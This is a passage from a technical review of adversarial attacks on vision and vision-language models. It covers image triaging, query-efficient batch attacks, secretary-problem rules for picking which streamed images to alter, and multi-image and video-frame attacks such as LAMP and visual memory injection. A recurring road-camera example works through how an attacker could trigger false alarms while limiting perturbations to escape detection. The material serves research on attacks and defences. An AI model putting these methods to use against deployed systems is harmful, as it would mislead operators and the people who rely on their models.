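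More information can't fully explain triaging's gain, however, because most of that gain came from simple statistics of the clean image. Such statistics may be more useful on a narrower task. Road-camera images differ mainly in light, weather, traffic and viewpoint, and a predictor trained on attacks against them can learn how much each statistic matters. Object Texture Intensity, by contrast, applies the same formula to photographs of hundreds of subjects, including harps and sturgeon.

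A narrow task can also make the attack itself easier. If the models in the road task could answer only "accident" or "no accident", any change of answer was a success. In *VisInject*, where the attacker wanted a specific phrase, the patterns changed many answers but almost never produced that phrase.

One explanation is that triaging finds images already close to a wrong answer. Even if existing false alarms are excluded, it may favour images on which almost any disturbance changes the model's answer. An attack that succeeds on such an image achieves the attacker's goal, but it does not show that the pattern is powerful, because random noise might have had the same effect.

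To separate these explanations, an evaluator could take one victim model and the 10,000 road images, remove every image that already causes a false alarm, and choose 100 images at random, 100 by texture and 100 by triaging. The evaluator would then test the victim on each chosen image twice, once with δ and once with random noise of the same size. If δ caused 85 false alarms among the triaged images and noise caused 40, almost half of the successes would need no special pattern. If noise caused only two, closeness to a wrong answer would not be enough to explain the result.

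The evaluator could then repeat the comparison with 1,000 images in each group to measure the effect of the budget, and with a separate perturbation for each image to measure the effect of a universal pattern. They could test the effect of the narrow task by asking for a free description of the same images, or by using photographs from many settings. If triaging kept its lead over texture in every version, the most likely reason would be that it uses information from actual attacks.

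### When queries are the scarce resource

Some attackers can query the victim but must limit their queries because each one costs money or could expose them. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) consider an attacker who has a large pool of images and wants a certain number of successful attacks with as few queries as possible. They study image classifiers, with a separate perturbation for each image. The victim returns a probability for every class, and it correctly classifies every image in the pool before perturbation.

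Their attack has two phases. The attacker first perturbs the images on surrogate models and submits each altered image to the victim once, starting with the most promising. Images that fool more surrogates come first, and ties are broken in favour of images that needed fewer optimisation steps. Levy and colleagues later used the surrogates' confidence to break ties.

If too few of these attempts succeed, the attacker goes back to the failures and searches for a better perturbation by trial and error, starting from the altered image that failed. The answer from the first phase shows how close each image came. For a targeted attack, Suya and colleagues rank the images by the loss

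max(0, log p₁ − log pₜ),

where pₜ is the victim's probability for the wanted answer and p₁ is its highest probability for any other answer. An image with p₁ = 0.50 and pₜ = 0.40 has a loss of 0.22, while one with p₁ = 0.60 and pₜ = 0.15 has a loss of 1.39. The attacker continues with the first.

Choosing which images to perturb could save many queries, because some images take far fewer than others. In one targeted attack on ImageNet, the easiest 10% of the images that needed a search took an average of 1,522 queries each, compared with about 14,800 for all images.

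In the most striking result, the two-phase attack needed an average of 20.4 queries to get ten successes from a pool of 1,000 images against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. A perfect ranking would have required 10 queries, and attacking the images in random order took 24,054.

Most of this reduction in queries comes from trying every image once before starting any search, rather than from choosing images well. In the random-order test, the attacker ran a full search of up to 4,000 queries on each image before moving on to the next. Submitting each altered image once in random order would have produced ten successes after 100.8 queries. This change alone therefore reduces the number of queries by a factor of about 240, and ranking the images reduces it by a further factor of five.

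On ImageNet, the ranking in the first phase helped less. With a pool of 100 images, the first success took 28 queries on average. Only about three of the 100 altered images fooled the victim directly, and a random order would find the first of them after about 25 queries. The full attack still reduced the number of queries needed for ten successes to 78,844, from 285,855 in random order. A perfect ranking would have needed 34,949.

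In the second phase, ranking the failures by the victim's answers took fewer queries than ranking them with the surrogates. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, Suya and colleagues needed 1,248 queries to find ten more successes when they ranked by the victim's loss, 3,465 when they ranked by the number of steps on the surrogates, and 26,336 in random order.

It also mattered whether the victim's loss was measured on clean or altered images. In a version without surrogates, Suya and colleagues ranked the clean images by the victim's loss and started each search from the clean image. This worked well on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the first success took 32,490 queries, compared with 22,178 in random order. They suggest that ImageNet models fit natural photographs so closely that the loss on a clean photograph is a poor guide to how hard it is to attack. Image triaging also relies on clean images, but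 it learns which features matter from attack results, so it may not fail in the same way.

An attacker could also use the victim's answers to improve the surrogates during the attack. Suya and colleagues retrained their surrogates on altered images the victim had labelled. For one of their search methods, this raised the transfer rate on handwritten digits from 60.6% to 77.9% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 65.6% to 33.4%. They suspect the altered images were too similar to one another to be good training data.

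The best surrogates depended on how the victim had been trained. Suya and colleagues tried all 31 combinations of five surrogates, two of which were adversarially trained, and none did well against both ordinary and adversarially trained victims. The three ordinary surrogates together had a transfer rate of 65.6% against an ordinary victim and 9.4% against an adversarially trained one. The two adversarially trained surrogates together had rates of 18.1% and 37.8%, respectively. Expected transferability has the same weakness, because the score's accuracy depends on how well the attacker guesses which models belong in F.

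An attacker with one fixed pattern can use only part of this method. They can't search for a better perturbation when an image fails, so each altered image either works or has to be dropped. But they could query the victim with clean images, which wouldn't reveal the pattern. The road attacker might submit the 500 clean images at the top of their ranking, set aside any that already raise an alarm, and alter the 100 to which the victim gives the highest probability of an accident. The victim would have to return its probabilities, and the ImageNet result suggests that these may not always improve the ranking.

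## Choosing when images arrive one at a time

An attacker who sits between the cameras and the road authority's model can't rank the day's 10,000 images, because most haven't been taken yet. Mladenovic and colleagues call this the online threat model. The attacker knows the number of images, n, in advance, sees each one once, and can alter at most k of them. Every decision is final. The attacker can set n by choosing how long to be active. For example, they might alter a self-driving car's sensor data only while it is in a particular place.

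An image's value is how much the attacker gains by altering it. Mladenovic and colleagues measure this with the victim model's loss on the altered image, or a surrogate model's loss if the attacker has no access to the victim. A prediction from image triaging could be used instead.

Waiting makes sense only because the attacker's scores are uncertain. An attacker who knew which images could be attacked successfully could simply alter the first 100 of them. But when an image has an estimated 70% chance of success, the attacker has to decide whether to use one of the 100 attempts on it or save the attempt for a better image that may never arrive.

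### The k-secretary problem

Mathematicians call this decision the secretary problem. An employer who wants to hire the best of n candidates interviews them in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. *Online Auctions and Generalized Secretary Problems* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three candidates. Picking one at random gives a one-in-three chance of hiring the best. The employer does better by rejecting the first candidate, then hiring the second if they are better than the first, and otherwise the third. This succeeds whenever the second-best candidate comes first, and also when the order is worst, best, second-best. These are three of the six possible orders, so the chance rises to one half.

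With n images and k = 1, the attacker watches the first t images without altering any, then alters the first one that scores higher than all of those. Suppose the best image of the day is at position j, after the watched part. The attacker gets as far as this image only if the best of the j − 1 images before it was among the t watched, since otherwise they would already have used their one attempt. The chance of this is t/(j − 1). The best image is equally likely to be at any of the n positions, so the overall chance of altering it is

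(t/n) × [1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)].

If n is large and the attacker watches a share α of the images, this is approximately α ln(1/α). It is highest at α = 1/e, or about 37%, where the chance of success is also 1/e. For the road images, the attacker would watch the first 3,679 and then alter the next image that beats them all. This gives a 37% chance of finding the single best image among 10,000, and no rule can guarantee a higher chance when n is large.

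In the k-secretary problem, the attacker makes up to k choices and wants the highest expected total value. Researchers judge a rule by its competitive ratio, which is

average total over all orders of the images / total of the k highest values.

Once n is large, a rule has a competitive ratio of at least C if, for every possible set of values, its average result over random orders is at least C times what the attacker could have achieved with hindsight. The result for a single stream can be much better or worse than this average.

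### VIRTUAL and VIRTUAL+

Mladenovic and colleagues propose VIRTUAL+, a simpler version of an older rule called VIRTUAL. Under both rules, the attacker first watches t images without altering any and keeps a reference list of the k highest scores. The attacker then compares each later image's score with the lowest score on the list, leaving the image unaltered if its score is lower and replacing the lowest score with the new one if it is higher.

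The rules differ in when the attacker also alters the new image. Under VIRTUAL, the attacker alters it only if its score replaced one from the watched images. The list starts with k such scores and each alteration removes one, so the attacker can never exceed the budget of k images. Under VIRTUAL+, the attacker alters every image that gets onto the list until they have altered k.

Suppose k = 2 and the four watched images score 0.30, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.40. The reference list is then 0.55 and 0.40, and six more images follow.

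| New score | Reference list before it | VIRTUAL+ | VIRTUAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55, 0.40 | Let through | Let through |
| 0.45 | 0.55, 0.40 | Alter | Alter |
| 0.25 | 0.55, 0.45 | Let through | Let through |
| 0.60 | 0.55, 0.45 | Alter | Let through, but add to the list |
| 0.90 | 0.60, 0.55 | Let through (no attempts left) | Alter |
| 0.50 | 0.90, 0.60 (VIRTUAL only) | Let through (no attempts left) | Let through |

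VIRTUAL and VIRTUAL+ differ on the image that scores 0.60. That score replaces 0.45, which did not come from the watched images, so VIRTUAL skips the image and still has an attempt left for the one that scores 0.90. Its total is 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35. VIRTUAL+ uses its last attempt on the 0.60 image, for a total of 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05. The best total in hindsight is 1.50.

VIRTUAL does better on this stream, but its selectivity is usually a disadvantage. If the images come in random order and the attacker watches the first 37%, VIRTUAL uses only about 63% of the attack budget on average, so an attacker with 100 attempts would typically leave about 37 unused.

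The printed version of VIRTUAL+ contains a small error. It lets the attacker alter another image if they have altered "at most k" so far, so in the example they could alter a third image, the one that scores 0.90. The condition should be fewer than k, as in the proof for general k.

### What the rules guarantee

For k = 2, the competitive ratio of VIRTUAL+ follows from a short calculation. One of the two best images of the day always scores high enough to get onto the list, so if it arrives after the watching phase, the attacker alters it unless they have already used both attempts. The image at position p is among the two best so far with probability 2/p, whatever happened earlier. When a share x of the stream has passed, the chance that the attacker has used neither attempt is therefore about (α/x)², and the chance that they have used exactly one is about (α/x)² × 2 ln(x/α). Adding these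 and averaging over all arrival times gives

α[3(1 − α) + 2α ln α].

The attacker reaches the maximum, 0.427, by watching about 38% of the images. Mladenovic and colleagues prove a similar formula for every k ≥ 2.

Albers and Ladewig (2019), in *New Results for the k-Secretary Problem*, analyse a simpler rule called SINGLE-REF. The attacker first observes some images, sets a fixed threshold at their r-th highest score, and alters the first k later images that score above it. The table compares the guarantees of the three rules.

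| k | VIRTUAL | VIRTUAL+ | SINGLE-REF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.427 | 0.4119 |
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.457 | 0.4449 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.4769 | 0.4785 |
| 100 | 0.368 | At most 0.622 | 0.75 |

Mladenovic and colleagues claim the best ratio among rules of this type for all k below 5, but at k = 4 SINGLE-REF is slightly ahead. They cite Albers and Ladewig (2020), a revised version of the same paper that gives the SINGLE-REF figure as only 0.47, which may explain the mistake. More complicated rules can do better than either. For k = 2, Albers and Ladewig mention one that guarantees 0.4920.

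With the road attacker's budget of k = 100 attempts, SINGLE-REF has a clear advantage in theory. An attacker using VIRTUAL+ watches 37.8% of the stream, and on average the same share of the best images passes in that time, so VIRTUAL+'s ratio can't exceed 62.2%. Larger budgets generally help the attacker because one bad decision matters less. Kleinberg showed in 2005 that the best possible ratio approaches 1 as k grows, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√k.

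### When the scores come from a surrogate

These guarantees assume that the attacker sees each image's true value. An attacker with only a surrogate sees an estimate, and Mladenovic and colleagues call this version the stochastic k-secretary problem. They assume that each of the k truly best images has a probability of at least γ of being among the surrogate's top k. If the estimates are independent, the competitive ratio of VIRTUAL+ is at least γ times its original value. With k = 4 and γ = 0.5, the guarantee falls from 0.4769 to about 0.24.

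γ may be low for real models. On MNIST, the victim and the surrogate each had a top 1,000 images, and these lists shared only 324 with one attack and 230 with another. Two random selections of 1,000 from the 10,000 images would share about 100. With γ = 0.32, the formula would guarantee at most about a fifth of the hindsight total.

Attackers can still do well despite such a weak guarantee, because they don't need the best images. In one test on CIFAR-10 with k = 1,000, VIRTUAL+ picked only 28.7% of the 1,000 best images, but 85.2% of its choices fooled the victim. Under the theory, altering an image of middling value counts as a loss, even if that image would fool the victim just as surely as the best one.

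### Results on image classifiers

Mladenovic and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. They shuffled each test set, presented the images one at a time, and used a surrogate model to compute a new perturbation for each image, with the surrogate's loss as the score. They computed the perturbations with either FGSM, which takes a single step, or PGD, which refines the perturbation over 40 steps and is normally stronger. They repeated this for 1,000 orders on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but ran only five trials on ImageNet.

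The table gives success at budget for k = 100. The robust victims are adversarially trained.

| Victim | Attack | Random choice | VIRTUAL+ | Reported upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 47.8% | 82.5% | 84.7% |
| MNIST | PGD | 67.2% | 49.3% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 59.2% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 70.4% | 80.1% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 66.3% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 72.5% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
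| MNIST, robust | FGSM | 2.1% | 42.2% | 55.0% |
| MNIST, robust | PGD | 1.9% | 32.8% | 39.9% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | FGSM | 32.6% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | PGD | 38.9% | 97.1% | 100.0% |

The upper-bound figures don't fit their description as the result of choosing images by the victim's true loss. On the robust MNIST classifier, FGSM fools the victim on 2.1% of images, or about 210 out of 10,000. Ranking by the victim's own loss should put nearly all of these first and reach about 100% at k = 100, but the reported figure is 55%. The figures look more like the result of ranking the whole collection by the surrogate's scores. If so, they still show how much the attacker loses by having to decide without seeing later images. Against ordinary classifiers, that gap was at most about two points.

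The MNIST results for PGD look strange because random choice beats the upper bound. The problem is probably in the random baseline. It should be about the same at any attack budget k, but for FGSM on MNIST it falls from 64.1% at k = 10 to 45.7% at k = 1,000. Each test used a random pair of surrogate and victim models, and the baseline may have depended heavily on which pairs were drawn. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the baseline hardly changes with k.

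SINGLE-REF came close to VIRTUAL+ at k = 100, with 84.0% for FGSM on CIFAR-10, but dropped to 66.0% at k = 1,000, where VIRTUAL+ still reached 85.2%. The drop is weak evidence about the rule itself, because Mladenovic and colleagues had no published settings for so large a budget and chose their own. They watched 1,300 of the 10,000 images and used the 40th highest score as the threshold, which only about 270 of the remaining 8,700 images would beat. The tests always used all k attempts, so most of the other 730 were probably little better than random choices.

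### Weak attacks and robust models

On CIFAR-10, PGD fools the victim more often than FGSM when the attacker picks images at random (70.4% against 59.2%), but FGSM does better when the attacker uses VIRTUAL+ (86.3% against 80.1%). This is because the surrogate's loss separates successes from failures better for FGSM. Mladenovic and colleagues found that many PGD perturbations failed on the victim despite producing a high loss on the surrogate, probably because PGD's 40 steps of optimisation can raise that loss on almost any image, including those on which the attack won't transfer. FGSM's single step succeeds mainly on images that are easy to attack, so a high loss is a better sign that the attack will transfer.

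A universal pattern may resemble FGSM in this respect, because the attacker doesn't adjust it to each image. Nobody appears to have tested this with the online rules.

Adversarial training can also make the selected attacks more successful. When images are chosen at random, FGSM works on 59.2% of them against the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers and 32.6% against the robust one. When VIRTUAL+ chooses the images, the success rate rises to 86.3% against the ordinary classifiers and 96.5% against the robust one. Fewer attacks work on the robust model, but those that do are easier to identify by their high surrogate loss. On MNIST, the robust model remains much harder to attack even with careful selection (42.2% success, compared with 82.5% without adversarial training), because few of its images are vulnerable.

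Part of the CIFAR-10 result may come from errors the victim model would have made without an attack, because the tests also count those images. Adversarial training often makes such errors more common.

### When the order is not random

The guarantees above depend on the images arriving in random order. In the tests they did, because the researchers shuffled unrelated photographs. Babaioff and colleagues point out that without random order, no rule for choosing one item can guarantee more than a share of the best value proportional to 1/n. In their example, each value is many times larger than the last until, at some unknown point, the values fall back to 1, so the chooser can't tell whether the current value is the peak.

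In the earlier example, the order in which the ten scores arrive can greatly change the total. If they arrive from lowest to highest, an attacker using VIRTUAL+ watches the first four images, which score 0.20 to 0.35, and then alters the next two, for a total of 0.85. If they arrive from highest to lowest, the attacker watches the best four and no later image beats the list, so the total is 0. With hindsight, the attacker could have reached 1.50 in either case.

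Road images have trends of this kind. Suppose each of the 100 cameras sends an image every 14.4 minutes, starting at midnight, and the attacker watches the first 38% of the images, until just after nine in the morning. If the sun rises at about that time and daylight images score higher than night images, each of the next 100 images gets onto the reference list, and the attacker uses the whole attack budget on one image from each camera. The best images may come in the evening, when the attacker has no attempts left.

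Video frames are even further from a random order. At 25 frames a second, 10,000 frames last less than seven minutes. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so high scores are likely to come in runs. An attacker who starts altering frames when such a run begins may use all 100 attempts on four seconds of one scene. These attempts would probably succeed or fail together, and even if all 100 succeeded, the road authority would have no reason to send more than one crew. Stateful detection may also find a run of altered frames more easily than scattered ones.

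Similar frames can also help the attacker, because one frame's score is a good predictor of the next one's. The attacker could wait while scores rise and act when they level off, which is impossible when each image is unrelated to the last. None of the online selection papers discussed here measures how strongly attack scores correlate between consecutive frames, so whether this benefit outweighs the harm is unclear. A fair test would keep each video's frames in their original order and count successes per scene as well as per frame.

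With earlier footage, the attacker would depend less on the watching phase. *Competitive Analysis with a Sample and the Secretary Problem* (Kaplan, Naori and Raz, 2019) studies a chooser who sees a random sample of the input beforehand. For a single choice and a random order, the guarantee rises from 37% without a sample to about 63% when the sample is at least as large as the stream that follows. The paper also proves guarantees for a sample followed by the worst possible order. But yesterday's footage is not a random sample of today's. If fog raises all of today's scores, a threshold based on yesterday's scores is too low, and the attacker runs out of attempts early.

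### Timing attacks on agents

Researchers had studied when to attack before anyone connected the question with the secretary problem. They attacked agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards how to act in a game or another environment. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) altered what game-playing agents saw at only some moments of a game, partly to avoid detection. In five Atari games, this strategically timed attack reduced the agents' rewards as much as attacking at every step did, with a quarter as many attacks.

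Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the number of attacked steps to one or two with the Critical Point Attack. This method needs some knowledge of the task, so they also developed the Antagonist Attack, which trains a second agent to choose which steps to attack. At each step, the second agent takes in the current state and returns a wrong action and a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.5, the attacker perturbs the state to make the victim take that action.

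These counts aren't comparable with the road attacker's k. One wrong move at a critical moment can lose a game because everything afterwards depends on it, whereas a false alarm on one road image doesn't affect the answer to the next. Mladenovic and colleagues also object that both methods need full access to the victim and a training period in which the attacker interacts with the environment. The attacker may therefore have seen and scored similar situations before the attack, while an attacker in the online threat model sees each image only once.

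### Vision-language models

There appears to be no published test of online selection on a vision-language model. The closest work deals with related limits. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) attacks models that process driving videos and uses the differences between adjacent frames, but it studies how to perturb the video rather than which moments to leave alone. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) attacks models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Its attacker can restrict the perturbation to a small share of the patches within an image, with a size limit of 4/255, which makes each altered image less conspicuous but doesn't reduce how many images are altered.

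When a model takes a whole video at once instead of one image at a time, it may skip the frame an attacker chose to alter. According to *VidDoS* (2026), such models read only some of the frames and combine information across them, which weakens faint perturbations before they reach the language model. If the model reads every tenth frame and the attacker doesn't know which ones, even the best-chosen frame has only a 10% chance of being read.

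## Perturbing a few images among many in a single query

In the road example so far, the model has received each image in a separate query. Many vision-language models also accept several images, or a video, in one query and give a single answer about all of them. The road authority might send ten successive images of a junction in one query and ask whether there has been an accident. An attacker who alters two of the ten has to change an answer that also depends on eight clean images.

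*LAMP* assumes an attacker in a similar position, who places adverts on a web page or posts images in its comments. A model that processes the page receives the attacker's images along with everyone else's. The attacker doesn't know how many images there will be, what order they will come in, or which model will process them.

### Why clean images weaken an attack

A language model combines images through attention. At each layer, every token (here, one image vector or one piece of text) takes in information from itself and the tokens before it, in proportion to weights that add up to 1. If the model spreads its attention evenly over ten images when it answers, two altered images supply 20% of the visual information, whereas the altered image in a single-image query supplies all of it. A perturbation that is barely strong enough to work on a single image can therefore fail when the query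 also contains unaltered images.

The protection that clean images provide depends on the question. If the road authority asks whether any of the ten images shows an accident, one image altered to look like a crash may be enough to cause a false alarm. An attacker who wants to hide a crash visible in all ten images probably has to alter most of them.

An adversarial pattern's effect also depends on the image's position. A single image always appears in the same place in the prompt, whereas prompts with several images usually label them "image 1", "image 2" and so on. The model learns to link each label to the image beside it, so a pattern that works in the first position may fail in the second.

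### How LAMP spreads its effect

LAMP trains a small, fixed set of universal patterns, normally two, and adds each to a different image. It trains the patterns together so that they can reinforce each other. It uses Mantis-CLIP, an open model built for questions about several images, as the surrogate, and trains on 17,000 of that model's instruction examples. The method minimises the sum of five losses by changing only the patterns.

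Two of the losses would also work for a single image. One lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the other pushes the language model's internal vectors away from those it computes for the clean input.

The third loss disturbs attention across the images. The method runs the surrogate on the clean and altered inputs and matches each set of attention weights from one run with the most similar set from the other. It then tries to increase one of the largest remaining gaps, because an average would hide a big change that affects only a few tokens. For example, gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 have an average of only 0.3.

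The fourth, which *LAMP* calls the "contagious" loss, makes perturbed tokens influence clean ones. It is

−(1/B) Σ Aᵢⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention that clean token i pays to perturbed token j. The sum runs over all such pairs in every layer and every attention head (one of several attention calculations that a layer does in parallel), and B is the total number of heads. Minimising this loss raises the attention that clean tokens pay to perturbed ones. If a clean image's tokens used to take 10% of their information from the altered images and now take 40%, the model's representation of the clean image changes although none of its pixels have.

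This influence can only run forwards, because a token cannot attend to later tokens. Altering the first image can affect every later image, while altering the last can affect only the text after it.

The last loss is meant to keep the pattern from depending on the image's position. It penalises attention from an altered image's tokens to their own number label, such as the "2" in "image 2".

### Results at a size limit of 12/255

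The tests used five sets of questions about several images: Mantis-Eval, NLVR2, BLINK, Q-Bench and MVBench. The main comparison covers seven models. Every pattern came from Mantis-CLIP, so the results for the other six models depend on transfer. The baselines included C-PGC, two other universal attacks (UAP-VLP and Doubly-UAP), and the image jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues. The table shows success rates averaged over the five sets, with LAMP perturbing two images.

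| Victim model | Best earlier attack | LAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis-CLIP (the surrogate) | 51.5% | 71.9% |
| Mantis-SIGLIP | 51.6% | 71.9% |
| Mantis-Idefics2 | 49.2% | 72.4% |
| VILA-1.5 | 56.1% | 76.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 58.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 64.4% | 79.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 62.5% | 79.4% |
| Average | 56.3% | 75.8% |

The rates ranged across question sets from 59.7% on NLVR2 to 85.7% on BLINK. X-Transfer averaged about 47%, but this comparison tested it only on Mantis-CLIP.

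Attacks rarely do better on unfamiliar models than on their own surrogate, but here both *LAMP* and the earlier attacks do. One possible reason is that the success rates include questions the models get wrong without any attack. *LAMP* defines success as an incorrect output and doesn't mention removing such questions. In NLVR2, a model has to say whether a sentence about two photographs is true, so random guessing would already give a "success rate" of 50%. *LAMP*'s lead over the earlier attacks is more reliable than the rates, because all the attacks were tested on the same questions.

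The spread to clean images accounts for less of that lead than the paper's emphasis suggests. On Mantis-CLIP and Mantis-Eval, the loss on the correct answer alone gave a success rate of 59.6%. Successively adding other losses raised the rate to 63.7% with the loss on internal vectors, 68.7% with the attention loss, 71.9% with the contagious loss and 73.4% with the position loss. The contagious loss added about 3 percentage points. An appendix reports that it raised the rate from 61.1% to 73.4%, but this conflicts with the paper's own comparison of loss combinations, where the rate without it is 70.3%.

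LAMP's lead is about as large on questions about a single image, where there are no clean images to influence. On Mantis-CLIP, it beat C-PGC by 21 points on Mantis-Eval and by 23 points on each of two single-image sets. Much of its advantage must therefore come from something else, perhaps from attacking the language model's calculations as well as the encoder's output.

Perturbing two images instead of one raised the success rate considerably, but perturbing more added little. *LAMP* attributes this to contagion: two perturbed images affect the clean ones so strongly that more are unnecessary. But the test used only Mantis-CLIP and the 217 questions in Mantis-Eval. If most of these questions come with two or three images, perturbing two leaves at most one clean, and the success rate would level off even without contagion. In NLVR2, perturbing two images covers both photographs. A test with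 two perturbed images among twenty would show much more clearly how far their influence spreads to clean images.

The attack still depends somewhat on the position of the altered images. It worked best on the first two images, slightly less well on the last two, and worst on the first and last. The forward direction of attention explains why the first two positions are best, but not why altering the first and last works less well than altering the last two.

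### A few frames of a video

A video is a query with many images, most of them nearly identical. *FMM-Attack* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to mislead video-language models by altering only some of the frames. It computes a new perturbation for each video, with full access to the victim model. A small network estimates the optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next, and the attack alters the K frames with the largest average flow. Li and colleagues argue that these frames differ most from their neighbours and contain more information about the answer.

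They tested this on Video-ChatGPT with perturbations limited to 16/255, and GPT-3.5 rated how well each answer matched the correct one, out of 5. The average score was 3.20 for clean videos. It fell to 2.75 when they altered 20% of the frames, 2.62 at 40%, 2.22 at 60%, 2.00 at 80% and 1.64 at 100%. More than half of the drop came after the first 40% of frames.

Choosing frames by movement hardly helped. With 20% of frames altered, the average score was 2.75 for the frames with the most movement, 2.76 for a run of consecutive frames and 2.78 for randomly chosen frames. Li and colleagues say their method does better than both alternatives at every share of frames, which is roughly true of these scores, but most of the differences are too small to matter. They also call the attack effective with fewer than 20% of frames altered, although 20% is the smallest share in this comparison.

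Attacks on video classifiers choose frames in other ways. *TenAd* (2025) describes one in which the attacker removes each frame in turn, records how much the classifier's output changes, and alters the frames whose removal changes it most. Another uses reinforcement learning to select frames. *TenAd* objects that the first method judges frames one by one and so can miss a combination that works well. The first method also needs a query for every frame, or 150 for a five-second clip at 30 frames a second.

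Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest measurements of how success depends on the share of altered frames, in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*. They ran the movement-based attack on Video-LLaMA, which reads at most eight frames of each video, and counted how many of those frames were altered. They scored only questions that the model had answered correctly for the clean video.

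| Share of frames altered | Altered frames among the eight read | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 23.1% |
| 30% | 2.67 | 28.5% |
| 50% | 4.02 | 34.3% |
| 70% | 5.87 | 41.0% |
| 90% | 7.36 | 58.4% |
| 100% | 8.00 | 64.1% |

Each additional altered frame raises the success rate by roughly 4 points up to about six frames, and by around 10 points after that. This suggests that even one or two clean frames protect many answers. In *LAMP*, by contrast, the second altered image made the largest difference. This may be partly because the movement-based attack has no loss that spreads its influence to clean frames. The last step in the table is less certain than the others, because Huang, Jiang and colleagues also report 64.1% for a modified attack that, unlike the original, does not favor small perturbations.

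### Frames the model never reads

Huang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the low rates for small shares to the attack picking frames with a lot of movement, while the model takes frames at regular intervals and so misses many of the altered ones. The counts in the table support a milder version of this claim, since choosing frames by movement is no worse than choosing at random, but far worse than knowing which frames the model will read. When the attack alters 10% of the frames, an average of 1.35 of the eight frames the model reads are altered, compared with 0.8 expected from a random choice. At 50%, the averages are 4.02 and 4.

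*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) lists the frames that Qwen3-VL, a newer open model, reads from a 150-frame clip. Set to one frame per second, the model reads only frames 0, 50, 99 and 149, so an attacker who alters frames 60 to 74, which make up 10% of the video, changes none of the frames the model reads. At two frames per second, it reads ten evenly spaced frames, one of which is in the altered stretch. At four frames per second, it reads twenty, including two from that stretch.

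If the attacker scatters the 15 altered frames at random, the model still misses all of them about 65% of the time when it reads four frames and 34% of the time when it reads ten. But an attacker who knows the sampling rule can alter just the four frames the model will read, less than 3% of the video, and control its entire visual input.

Even when a model reads an altered frame, it may blend that frame with clean ones. Qwen3-VL's encoder processes sampled frames in pairs, so if frames 0 and 50 form a pair and only frame 50 is altered, the content of both goes into the same vectors. This blending probably helps explain why earlier attacks that perturbed frames individually had almost no effect when tested in *VidDoS*, a paper on attacks meant to make video models give extremely long answers.

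When the attacker doesn't know which frames the model will sample, attacks have usually perturbed every frame instead of only a few. Huang, Jiang and colleagues divide each video into short clips, compute a perturbation for the first frame of each clip, and copy it to the rest of the clip. They used BLIP-2 as the surrogate and set the number of clips to 30% of the number of frames. The success rate averaged 58.0% on four video models, compared with 32.7% when the perturbations were not copied and only 30% of the frames were altered. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) also perturbs every frame. These results provide little evidence about attackers who cannot alter most of the video.

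### Few images in a query and few queries in a stream

The attack budget in earlier sections limits how many separately judged images an attacker can alter. *LAMP* limits how many images the attacker can alter within one query, but every query in its tests is attacked. Papers on triaging and papers on multi-image attacks can therefore both report success with "a small share of images" and mean different things.

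Suppose the road authority groups its 10,000 images into 1,000 queries of ten, and the attacker alters two images in each of ten queries. The attacker has then attacked 1% of the queries and altered 20% of the images in each, which amounts to 0.2% of all images.

Suppose two of the ten images are altered in each of 1,000 queries, and that one hypothetical pattern, A, causes a false alarm in 750 queries and another, B, in 200. A test like the one in *LAMP* would rank A far ahead. But an attacker with only ten queries could do better with B if the queries vulnerable to it are easy to recognise beforehand, because all ten could then cause false alarms. With A, the attacker can expect seven or eight if nothing in the clean images shows where it will fail.

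A good result for triaging also doesn't show how well an attack would work on multi-image queries. A pattern that works on 85 of the 100 top-ranked images when each is queried alone might work on all 85, or on none, when each is queried alongside nine clean images. The ranking would also have to account for these neighbours, which the attacker may not have seen. Nobody appears to have published a test that combines the two limits.

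At the success rates reported for Video-LLaMA, altering every frame of ten videos would produce about six wrong answers. Altering 10% of the frames in 100 videos of the same length would produce about 23, with the same total number of altered frames. An attacker who can alter only a limited number of frames therefore does better to spread them across many videos, unless only a few videos are within reach. These results count any wrong answer as a success, and a specific false answer may require many more altered frames per video.

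The two limits can also overlap. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) notes that an uploaded image stays in the model's context for the rest of the conversation and can influence every later answer. Its attack alters one image so that the model's answers look normal except when the user raises a chosen topic, which triggers the attacker's response. If the road authority kept a single conversation open all day, one image altered in the morning could in principle cause false alarms about clean images in the afternoon. The attack could then succeed on more images than it altered, which is impossible when each image gets its own query.

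## How the number of perturbed images affects detection

An attacker keeps the attack budget small mainly to avoid discovery. How well this works depends on how the defender looks for altered images. The road authority could run a detector on each camera image separately. It could search a record of earlier inputs for long series of near-copies, which attackers send when they improve a perturbation by trial and error. Or it could search many different images for a faint shared pattern.

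### Detectors that judge one image at a time

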